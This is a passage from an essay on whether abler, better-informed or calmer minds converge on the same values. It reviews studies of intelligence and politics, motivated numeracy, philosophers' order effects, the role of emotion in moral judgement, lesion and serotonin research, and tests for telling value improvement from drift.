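The genetic estimates are probably too large. Edwards and colleagues calculate that this part of their study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and significant effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates. None of the genetic results remained statistically significant after they controlled for education and income, but with those controls the study had too little statistical power to show whether the effect had disappeared. The genes might also influence politics in some other way, such as through personality. Even so, the sibling and genetic results make it more likely that intelligence itself has some effect on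 political views.

This evidence is still about averages. Before the researchers compared siblings, the link between intelligence and overall politics was 0.35. If we treat that as a correlation, people with the same intelligence would still differ in their politics about 94% as much as the whole population does, because √(1 − 0.35²) ≈ 0.94. We also can't tell from this figure whether the most intelligent people differ less among themselves than others do.

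The questions also do not separate values from beliefs. A person's answer about whether marijuana should be legal depends heavily on what they think the drug does. The question of whether obedience is among the most important virtues for children to learn is closer to one about values, but a parent might prize obedience only because it keeps children safe.

The economic results count against the idea that intelligence leads people to one correct view. Earlier studies had found that more intelligent people were very slightly more conservative about taxes and spending, but the more intelligent Minnesotans were less conservative. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people who joined the left for social reasons may have adopted its economic views as well. Partisans do change their economic views to match their side's. Support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82%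 after President Nixon introduced them.

Rafael Ahlskog found that a person's class background could reverse the relation between genetic scores and economic views. One explanation is that intelligent people are better at seeing what benefits their class. If that is right, greater intelligence would push rich and poor further apart on taxes, much as Hume's followers would predict.

### Able people and one-sided arguments

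Greater ability might lead people to agree more about values if it made them fairer to arguments they disliked. Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked students to judge arguments about abortion and about lowering the drinking age. The students rated arguments for their own side more highly, and those with higher ability scores did this about as much as the rest. Students with stronger opinions were more biased. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews this and similar work and concludes that intelligence has very little to do with the size of the bias. Most participants were university students, so the studies didn't compare people across the full range of ability.

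Kahan and Peters, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported something more worrying, that political division was greatest among people who were good with numbers. Participants had to interpret a small table of results. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of this kind of table:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell |
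|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In a table about gun control, crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (about 75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (about 84%). The figures therefore favour gun control, though someone who compares only 223 with 107 could conclude that it increases crime. Numerate people did better when the same sort of table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics. Kahan's explanation was that they used their skill selectively, checking the figures when the answer they got from comparing the raw counts displeased them.

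Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people's politics biased their answers, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected that the study's sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology, in emails reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2018). His objection was fair, since a small sample can easily miss such a difference. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) later tested 1,114 people with tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no political bias.

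Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, set out to answer Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each person read a table about one of five topics, including gun control, health care and taxes. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same margin whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the bias was smaller among the more numerate, though that difference could be due to chance.

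Stagnaro and colleagues give the better evidence here, and there is now little reason to believe that skill with numbers generally makes partisans more divided. Numerate people also showed the bias, but they could still agree with each other more often. In an invented example, a Democrat and a Republican read the same table, and the right answer suits the Democrat. If the Democrat has a 60% chance of getting it right and the Republican has a 51% chance, they give the same answer about half the time (0.60 × 0.51 + 0.40 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50). If both are more numerate and their chances are 80% and 71%, they agree about 63% of the time, although the gap is still 9 points. They agree more because the table has a right answer and both are more likely to find it. It is disputed whether a question such as how much liberty is worth a life has a right answer in this sense.

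### Philosophers and the order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Moral philosophers have practised reasoning about values for years, which ought to make them less easily swayed by such irrelevant details. Critics could say that the philosophers answered too quickly, or that real experts on these dilemmas would do better.

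Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, which were flipping a switch so that it kills one person instead and pushing a man in front of it. Across both groups, 24% of participants rated the two acts as morally equal when they saw the switch case first, compared with 45% when they saw the push case first. Many people who had just condemned the push apparently judged the switch more harshly to be consistent.

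In a further test, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so each would save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% did when they were described in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

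Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think carefully, consider other ways of describing each case and wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the problems in the study, or who said they already had a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the paired boxcar cases as equal when they saw them in one order, and 56% did when they saw them in the other.

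The wording affected even experts on this famous puzzle, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact. This weakens the defence that "200 people will be saved" might mean *at least* 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. A better defence is that a minute of thought during a survey is not much like writing a book on the subject. Philosophers' general principles were also steadier than their verdicts on cases. In the first study, the order of the dilemmas affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, but in the second, about 60% accepted it in either order.

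Path dependence can therefore persist even among people with a doctorate in philosophy, at least when they make quick judgements about hard cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the order effects. Training may also fail to remove differences that come from temperament. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that experts' opinions about free will varied with their personalities.

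### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers still disagree about the main theories of ethics after centuries of argument. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed nearly 1,800 of them, mostly in the English-speaking world. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and about 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

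They agree much more about some specific questions. Around 82% thought abortion in the first three months is permissible, about 75% thought capital punishment is not, and roughly 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. They were divided on eating meat, with about 48% accepting it and 45% favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet.

Training may not have produced even this much agreement. People who choose to become philosophers may already have similar views on abortion, and they spend their careers among colleagues who share them. But the survey may also understate how much philosophers agree, because it concentrated on questions they still argue about and left out those on which nearly everyone would give the same answer, such as whether slavery is wrong. The results fit the idea that thoughtful people can agree on many verdicts without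 agreeing on what explains them. That would be enough to guide an AI in familiar cases, but in unfamiliar ones, such as whether to replace humanity with happier creatures, the competing theories could have very different implications.

### Pills, and minds beyond the human range

The most direct test would be to make people cleverer and see what happened to their values, but existing drugs can't make people much cleverer. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in which healthy adults took a single dose of a stimulant or a placebo. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12, while dexamphetamine had no clear effect. The improvement from methylphenidate would move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

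The drugs may not even help with harder problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and moved more items around but packed slightly less valuable bags. These trials measured things like memory, attention and problem-solving. They didn't test whether anyone's values had changed, and one afternoon on Ritalin would probably be too short to find out.

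Differences in ability between people are much larger than the effects of these drugs, but they are tiny compared with the difference between Joe and galaxy Joe. The Minnesota results are therefore no useful guide to vastly enlarged minds, just as the running speeds of people of different heights are no useful guide to the speed of a man thirty metres tall, whose legs would break under his weight. If the shift of 0.26 standard deviations to the left for each standard deviation of intelligence continued indefinitely, a mind 100 standard deviations above average would be 26 standard deviations to the left of the average Minnesotan, which is far off the end of any political scale.

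### What would settle it

A long experiment could answer much of the question for ordinary human minds. Researchers could extend the imagined experiment on caged hens to people from several cultures. Some of them would spend a few years studying the best arguments from many traditions, with each group taking the arguments in a different order. The groups would have no contact with each other, because people who talk together may agree just to get along.

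The researchers would need to report how much people differed at the end, both within each group and between groups. Suppose everyone rates the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, and the answers in every group vary widely at first. If most answers in every group end up between 5 and 6, that would be good evidence that study leads people to similar values. If one group ends up near 3 and another near 8, the agreement within each may come from the reading order, as it did with Joe's two books, or from the people they studied with. If the people who studied still differ as much as those who didn't, defenders of convergence would have to say that a few years is not long enough.

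No experiment on people could settle whether minds much abler than ours would agree about values. Forethought suggests asking whether humans, aliens and AI systems would reach the same ethical views from very different starting points. Researchers could try a version of this by training AI systems to have different values, then giving them the same evidence and a long time to reason. But if the systems had all learned from the same human writing, they might agree for that reason alone.

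## Is emotion a distortion of judgement or part of it?

Many accounts of idealisation ask for calm as well as knowledge and good reasoning. Calm needs its own defence, because people can be brilliant while enraged, or serene while knowing very little. If emotion mostly distorts people's judgement of what matters, an idealised self should feel less than the actual person. But if emotion is part of that judgement, a calmer self may have lost something it needs.

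### The argument for a calm judge

Firth's observer lacks passions directed at particular people, such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. Firth wanted it to react to what someone did, not to who did it. If a judge's son and a stranger each steal a bicycle in the same circumstances, the judge may see his son's theft as less serious because he loves him. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt also asked for a calm frame of mind. Everyday regret gives this some support, since someone who sends a furious email at midnight often wishes by breakfast that they hadn't. But people also regret not having been angrier with a bully.

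In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the psychologist Joshua Greene compares quick emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. Quick emotional responses work well in situations that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for, such as a crying baby or a neighbour who cheats. Nothing has prepared people in this way to decide how much to spend on preventing a pandemic, so a quick feeling about it would be reliable only by luck. Greene concludes that people should rely more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

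He supports this with variations on the runaway boxcar. In his group's experiments, about 31% of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge by hand to save five others, but about 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The man dies either way, and for the same purpose. If it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses muscle, people's alarm at the push is partly a response to something irrelevant. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that no experiment can show that the use of muscle is morally irrelevant. That is a moral judgement, which may itself depend on feeling.

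Sympathy also responds poorly to differences in number. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a bird's death matters at all, it is hard to see why a hundred times as many deaths should matter only a tenth more. People may have pictured one exhausted bird with oily feathers, whichever number they read.

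A more famous result of this kind is less secure. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people who read about one hungry girl gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A 2023 replication with about a thousand people found no such difference. The bird study is still enough to show the problem, and doing the arithmetic seems to correct it.

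### What a judge without feelings would want

A defender of emotion can accept the arithmetic and ask why the judge cares about birds. Reason can establish that one pond will kill ten times as many birds as another, but according to Hume, it can't make anyone care. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A judge with no feelings could describe both outcomes in perfect detail and have no preference between them.

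Hume also explained why people think reason and passion conflict. Some passions are violent, such as rage. Others are calm, such as settled kindness or a concern for one's health in old age, and they cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On this account, the woman regrets her email because her steady affection for a friend has outlasted a burst of anger, not because reason has overruled her feelings.

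Firth could agree with much of this. His observer is otherwise an ordinary human being, and it must have some reaction to the acts it considers. So defenders of dispassion can accept a judge who has some feelings, and the dispute is mainly over which feelings to remove.

Hume held that a passion can't be true or false. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are judgements of value. On her account, her grief when her mother died was a recognition that someone of enormous importance in her life was gone for ever. We couldn't take away the grief and leave the recognition, because they are the same thing. If a daughter's idealised self felt no grief, that self would have to be unaware that her mother was dead or think that the death didn't much matter.

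A tourist may believe that a glass floor is safe and still be terrified to step on it. If fear is a judgement that one is in danger, she holds two contradictory judgements. Nussbaum can allow this, since people do hold contradictory beliefs, but it means that an emotional judgement can persist despite evidence that the person otherwise accepts. Grief for a mother raises the opposite problem, because it usually fades over the years although she is still dead and mattered just as much. Nussbaum's answer is roughly that the dead person comes to have a different place in the mourner's present life. That may be right, but someone could equally say that grief wears off as a headache does, without any change in judgement.

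In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Railton defends feeling as a way of learning. He argues that the systems behind emotion estimate how well or badly things are likely to go, and revise those estimates when events turn out better or worse than expected. For example, an experienced nurse might feel uneasy about a patient whose chart looks normal, without being able to say why. Her unease may come from slight changes in his colour and breathing, like those that preceded trouble in earlier patients. If we calmed her down, she might miss these signs.

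Greene and Railton both trust feelings that long experience has corrected. They disagree about how well such feelings carry over to new cases, and how often experience has corrected people's moral feelings in this way. The nurse finds out by evening whether her patient got worse. A magistrate who feels uneasy about a lenient sentence may learn whether the thief steals again, but he won't learn from any later event what the thief deserved.

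### Cool hours and hot ones

Bishop Joseph Butler wrote in 1726 about what people can justify to themselves when they "sit down in a cool hour", and philosophers still use the phrase. But if no facts about value exist apart from people's attitudes, why should their calm attitudes count for more than their heated ones?

Calm clearly improves some of people's beliefs. A man in a panic may run past the fire exit, and we should trust his calm opinion about where it is. This is a reason to prefer his calm judgement about means, but it doesn't show that his calm self has better ends. We can't show this by saying that calm is people's normal state, because someone who has been depressed for ten years is normally depressed. Most people would probably say that they want their calm self to be in charge, but they are usually calm when they say it, so the preference may itself be a product of calm.

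Suppose a woman visits a slaughterhouse on Monday and comes out determined never to eat meat again. By Friday she is calm and orders a steak. She may have got over a passing shock, or she may have stopped thinking about what she saw. We can't tell which from her calmness alone.

Loewenstein and others have found that calm people often misjudge what they will want when they are aroused or in pain, which he calls a hot–cold empathy gap. One of the studies he draws on followed 18 pregnant women. A month before the birth, and in early labour, they tended to prefer to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour many came to want it, and a month after the birth their preferences had moved back.

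The women may not have understood, when they were calm, how bad the pain would be. Or the pain may have temporarily overwhelmed something they valued, such as being fully alert when the child was born. Their later return to their original view seems to favour the second explanation, since by then they had been through labour. But people forget how pain felt, so the women may no longer have understood how bad it was.

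Findings by Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) strongly support calm. They asked 35 male students about their sexual preferences and behaviour, both in an ordinary state and while sexually aroused. Asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no, the students gave an average answer of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the ordinary state and 45 when aroused. The sample was small and the situations were imaginary, but nobody would want an idealised self to treat the aroused answers as the more authentic ones.

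An experiment on torture points the other way. Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) asked people to judge the use of cold in interrogations. People who answered with an arm in ice water thought the practice more painful and less acceptable than people with an arm in lukewarm water did. Those who had put an arm in ice water ten minutes earlier, and had since warmed up, judged it much as the lukewarm-water group did.

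This is awkward for anyone who hopes to combine calm with full understanding. Firth's observer is supposed to imagine every sensation vividly while feeling no passion, but real people seem to lose much of their understanding of how pain feels within minutes of its stopping. An idealised mind might do better, but its designer would have to give it an understanding of pain that ordinary calm doesn't provide.

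### Sorting feelings by their cause

The most promising compromise depends on where a feeling comes from. Integral emotion is caused by the thing a person is judging, while incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated. A juror's horror at photographs of the victim is integral, while her irritation about a late train that morning is incidental.

An idealisation could remove the juror's irritation, which Firth would count as a source of error, and leave her horror. Nussbaum would have no reason to object, because irritation about a train is not a judgement about the defendant, and Railton could agree that the juror has learned nothing about him from the train. The juror herself would probably agree once someone pointed out why she was in a bad mood. So the correction appeals to her own standards, as Fred's does when he learns which box holds the diamond.

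The distinction between integral and incidental emotion is harder to apply to grief. Suppose a widower is deciding whether to sell the house where he lived with his wife for forty years. His grief is integral to that decision, because the house matters to him partly as the home they shared. It would be incidental if it made him judge every exam paper he was marking to be worthless. But early grief can make the whole future look empty, including parts of it that his wife had no interest in. Her death causes both his sorrow about the house and his conviction that nothing is worth doing any more, so we can't tell from the cause whether that conviction is an insight into his new life or a mood that has spread to things unrelated to his loss.

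Disgust is a worse problem. Disgust at a foul smell in the courtroom is incidental, and nobody would object to removing its influence. But when a man feels sick at seeing two men kiss, the kiss itself causes his disgust, so the emotion is integral and the compromise would preserve it. Leon Kass defended some reactions of this kind in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), where he argued that revulsion at human cloning might express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. But people have felt just as certain of their revulsion at interracial marriage. Nussbaum defends emotion in general but distrusts disgust. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that it rests on an idea of contamination that usually corresponds to no real danger.

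Anger at injustice seems to be partly right and partly wrong. Suppose a woman discovers that her employer pays her 20% less than the men who do the same job. Without anger, she might do nothing about it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it makes matters worse for the angry person. Nussbaum, by contrast, argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this suffering would not repair the wrong. An idealiser who followed Nussbaum would keep the woman's sense that her employer had wronged her and remove her wish to see her manager humiliated. It isn't obvious that the two can be separated in an actual person, or that she would fight as hard without that wish.

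Fred's hatred of Steve is also integral, so the compromise would keep it. Defenders of idealisation who want to remove it need another reason, such as Fred's own disapproval of it.

The ice-water experiment shows that incidental feelings can be useful. The participants' pain came from ice water rather than interrogation, yet it seems to have helped them understand what they were judging. The same could be true of a magistrate who has just been evicted and has to rule on someone else's eviction. Her distress about her own case may bias her, but it may also teach her what eviction is like.

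### How much moods change moral judgements

Removing incidental emotion would change little if it has little influence. Early evidence suggested that its influence was large. In a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people telephoned on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives as a whole than people telephoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. But a 2013 study by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, using answers from more than a million Americans, found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction.

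The evidence that disgust makes moral judgements harsher has also weakened. Several experiments had found that people condemned wrongdoing more harshly when they smelled something bad or after they drank something bitter. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies and found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to about zero when they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eleven laboratories later repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people, twenty times as many as in the original, and the drink did not make their judgements harsher.

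Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2006) tested the effect of a good mood. After a comedy clip, 10 of 41 people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with 3 of 38 who had watched a dull documentary. Only 13 people approved in total, so a few different answers could have removed the effect.

The specific emotion may matter more than whether it is pleasant. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews an experiment in which disgust made people less willing to endorse harming someone in a dilemma and anger made them more willing. Both emotions are negative, but disgust makes people draw back and anger makes them approach. If emotions work like this, an idealiser can't correct for them just by subtracting the negative ones.

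Siegel and Crockett also describe a study by Bernhard Pastötter and colleagues that gives unusually good evidence of distortion. Negative emotion made people more likely to say that harming one person to save many was not permissible. But when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one, they were also more likely to say no. Negative emotion seems to have made people more likely to say no to whichever question they were asked. A tendency like this doesn't track the right answer to the dilemma, whatever that answer is.

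The changes that both sides could most easily accept may also make the least difference, since a passing mood doesn't seem to alter most moral judgements much. Long depression or chronic pain might, but experimenters can't induce those in a short study.

### Patients who feel less

Some brain injuries take away much of a person's social feeling and leave their intelligence almost intact. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They could reason well and knew the usual moral rules. A psychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, guilt and embarrassment, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people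 and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

Everyone responded to 50 imaginary situations. The patients answered much like the others when a situation involved no moral question or only an impersonal harm. Like everyone else, they refused to abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. They differed on the hardest cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. There, the odds that a patient would agree to the harm were nearly five times the odds for a healthy person.

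Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, doubted that the patients' choices showed a preference for the greater good. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the stories, who judged that only 8 of the 13 hardest were clear choices between the greater good and a duty not to harm. Koenigs's group then reanalysed the results using this classification. In the clear cases, the patients chose the greater good 71% of the time, compared with 51% for the healthy people and 49% for the other patients. When the harm would benefit only the person doing it, the patients accepted it 6% of the time, which was no more than usual. So the finding survived the criticism, and the patients were not simply indifferent to the rules.

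Greene could say that the patients reason about the numbers because no misleading emotion interferes, while Nussbaum could say that they have lost the ability to see why smothering a baby is terrible. The patients' answers fit both accounts, and we can't call the change an improvement or a loss without deciding what someone in that situation should do.

Evidence from other tasks makes it harder to see such patients as models of impartial concern. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 people with damage to this region, a very large group for such a rare injury. On each trial, participants could rest or squeeze a handle hard to earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. The patients earned about as much for themselves as the other participants did. For the stranger, they earned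 about 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than people with other brain injuries. These results make it more likely that patients who approve of sacrificing one person to save five care less than usual about the one, rather than more than usual about the five.

Research on depression supports separating the two in this way. *Effect of subclinical depression on moral judgment dilemmas* used a method that estimates people's reluctance to do harm separately from their concern for the best overall result. It reports that people with stronger depressive symptoms were less reluctant to do harm but no more likely to favour the best result. Their feelings about the victim were weaker.

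Ventromedial patients also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the intentions behind them, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies. If a woman puts sugar in a colleague's coffee believing it is poison, she does no harm, but most people still think she has done something very wrong. Neglecting her intention looks more like a loss of understanding, because nearly every moral theory treats an attempted murderer as someone to worry about.

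These patients are not calm either. Koenigs and colleagues point out that they can be short-tempered when provoked. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Ventromedial patients refuse unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they control their anger poorly. The injury removes guilt and compassion but leaves anger, which is close to the opposite of what Firth wanted.

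Stronger feeling can make people less willing to accept harm to save lives, as patients with a different injury show. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same 50 stories to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and for imagining scenes. In the hardest cases, the patients accepted the harm 34% of the time, compared with 65% for eleven healthy men. Their skin also showed stronger signs of arousal, even in stories with no moral content, and they said they had gone by gut feeling. The healthy men also described horror, but then pictured the consequences and thought about the lives they would save.

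The men with hippocampal damage tended not to picture the hardest scenes in detail, so we can't tell whether stronger feeling or weaker imagination explains their answers. McCormick and colleagues note that ventromedial damage can also impair imagination. Neither injury, then, leaves someone with a vivid imagination and no passion. The studies suggest that healthy people use feeling and imagination together, so it is risky to assume that an idealiser could reduce one without changing the other.

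### Knowing which cards to pick

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues argued in 1997 that emotion guides people to good choices before they can explain them. They gave four decks of cards to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Every card paid $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carried a fine. After fines, players lost an average of $250 for every ten cards they drew from the $100 decks and gained $250 for every ten from the $50 decks.

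The researchers stopped the game every so often and asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid those decks, while they apparently still couldn't say what was wrong with them. The patients didn't sweat beforehand and kept choosing badly. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept picking from them.

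Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They ran the game again with healthy people and asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and their reports often favoured the good decks before their choices did. So the game doesn't show that feelings reflect information the person isn't aware of. Players may have sweated because of what they had already learned.

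This doesn't explain why the patients chose badly, but Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah proposed a reason in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks start with several large wins and no fines, so players first learn to like them and later have to change their minds. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that the fines came early, ventromedial patients did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty seems to be unlearning an attraction. That fits Railton's idea that feeling has to keep up with experience, but gives less support to the idea that people need a bodily warning to choose well.

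Everyone in the game wanted to win money, so the experiments test whether emotion helps people find means to an end they already have. No version of the game could show whether emotion also helps them choose better ends.

### A drug that makes harm feel worse

Drugs can change healthy people's reactions for a few hours. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the action of the brain chemical serotonin. Each volunteer also took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which had been taken on a given day.

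In moral dilemmas, people on citalopram were less willing to kill one person to save several, but only when the harm was personal and emotionally striking. Nearly all of this effect came from people who had scored high on empathy. People on citalopram also refused fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the other player money.

These answers concerned imaginary deaths, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues used real pain in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015). They gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo and offered them money in exchange for electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. Each person made 172 choices, and the researchers carried out one at the end. People on the placebo wanted about 44p for each shock to the stranger, and people on citalopram wanted about 73p. The price of a shock to themselves rose almost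 as much, from 35p to 60p.

The drug therefore seems to have made harm in general weigh more heavily, rather than making people more concerned about others in particular. People on citalopram felt no better than the rest, and the measured differences in mood did not explain the results. The experiment is also not a clean test of making emotion stronger or weaker, because a person can become more reluctant to cause pain without feeling noticeably different.

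Citalopram seems to improve people's judgement if we think it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and to worsen it if we think it is right to save the five. *Normal Human Variation* reports that the philosopher John Harris, who generally supports using medicine to enhance people, doubts that the citalopram results amount to a moral improvement. He thinks education, example and moral reasoning are still the most reliable methods. A supporter of the drug could reply that education and example also change what people feel. But a teacher can give a pupil reasons to care about someone else's pain, and the pupil can examine them, whereas a pill changes how much the pain matters to her without giving her any reasons.

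The same chemical change can also have different effects on different people. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* (2021) describes an experiment with 73 volunteers, some of whom had a drink that temporarily lowers serotonin. The volunteers then looked at cartoons of someone being unjustly harmed, and imagined being the victim or the person responsible. Lower serotonin increased guilt mainly in people with high empathy, and annoyance in people with more psychopathic traits. An idealiser who adjusted everyone in the same way could make one person more remorseful and another more irritable.

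### Which feelings both sides would reduce

Both sides could agree to correct emotions that rest on false beliefs. If a father is furious with his son for breaking a window, but the neighbour's child broke it, someone should tell him. Nussbaum would insist on this, because on her account his anger is a mistaken judgement. Firth would also be satisfied, without anyone having to calm the father by other means.

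They could also agree to tell people where their moods come from. The juror can discount her irritation about the train once she notices it, or keep it if she decides it has taught her something relevant. This is safer than having an idealiser delete every incidental feeling, since some of them, like the pain of ice water, can be instructive.

It would be sensible to postpone irreversible decisions until rage, panic or craving has passed. A defender of emotion can accept the delay as long as people don't forget, once calm, what they noticed while the emotion was strong. The woman who visited the slaughterhouse could write down on Monday what she saw and why it appalled her, then read it on Friday before she orders. People can also use arithmetic alongside sympathy to deal with large numbers, without feeling any less for the single bird. A donor who multiplies the value of one bird by 200,000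 is still relying on the sympathy that made one bird matter.

This leaves emotions that are about the right thing, rest on true beliefs and persist after a night's sleep. Disgust at a kiss, anger at an unfair wage and horror at pushing a man to his death can all meet these conditions. The two sides would treat these emotions differently, and experiments can test only part of their disagreement.

Greene and Railton could test how well trained feelings carry over to unfamiliar cases. Researchers could ask experienced nurses to predict how much distress a new treatment will cause, half from their first feeling and half after careful analysis. They could then compare the predictions with what patients report. If the first feelings proved accurate even for treatments unlike any the nurses had seen, Greene would have less reason to distrust quick reactions to new problems. The experiment wouldn't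 show how much distress a longer life is worth, because it would only measure how well the nurses predict distress.

Researchers could ask people to judge the same questions when calm and when stirred up, and to record their reasons each time. Participants would later read both sets of reasons, once in each state, and say which judgement they stood by. If the woman from the slaughterhouse preferred her Monday judgement in both states, she would have a good reason to act on it that doesn't assume calm is better. If she preferred Monday's judgement whenever she was upset and Friday's whenever she was calm, more sessions would only repeat the disagreement, and she would need some other reason to choose between them.

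## How to tell an improvement in values from drift

If the woman who visited the slaughterhouse favours the verdict she reaches in whatever state she is in, calm or emotional, she needs another test of whether a change in her values is an improvement or only drift. People have proposed several, but sensible-sounding tests can give opposite results for the same change.

### Nine tests and five changes

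Each test gives a condition under which a change in someone's values counts as an improvement:

- True information: the change follows from something true that the person learned.
- Approval beforehand: the person knew what the change would be and approved of it before it happened.
- Approval afterwards: the person approves of the change once it has happened.
- Ratified steps: the change came in small steps, and the person approved each one just before it.
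- Dependence on content: whatever caused the change would not have worked equally well for any other value.
- Recognisable error: the change corrects an error that the earlier self could recognise.
- Competent judges: people who know both the old value and the new one prefer the new one.
- Many paths: the new value keeps turning up when people learn and reflect in different ways.
- Moral truth: the change brings the person's values closer to a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

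Some changes in values are easy to judge. The man who befriends the neighbours he used to despise has improved, but taking a pill that makes him adore gravel doesn't improve Fred. Five other changes are harder to judge.

A novel regularly turns altruists into egoists. It does so without falsehoods or bad reasoning, by making a selfish life look magnificent. A nurse who thinks of herself as an altruist is dismayed to learn that it would convert her too.

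People who spend time in a bliss machine come to regard its bliss as the highest good. The machine gives the brain a very strong reward of the same kind as it gets from travel, good food or love. A carpenter who now cares more about his children and his craft than about bliss knows that the machine would change his mind.

A week after her husband's death, a woman takes a drug that ends grief within a day. By the next evening she remembers everything about him but no longer minds that he is dead. The leaflet described this effect, and she wanted it.

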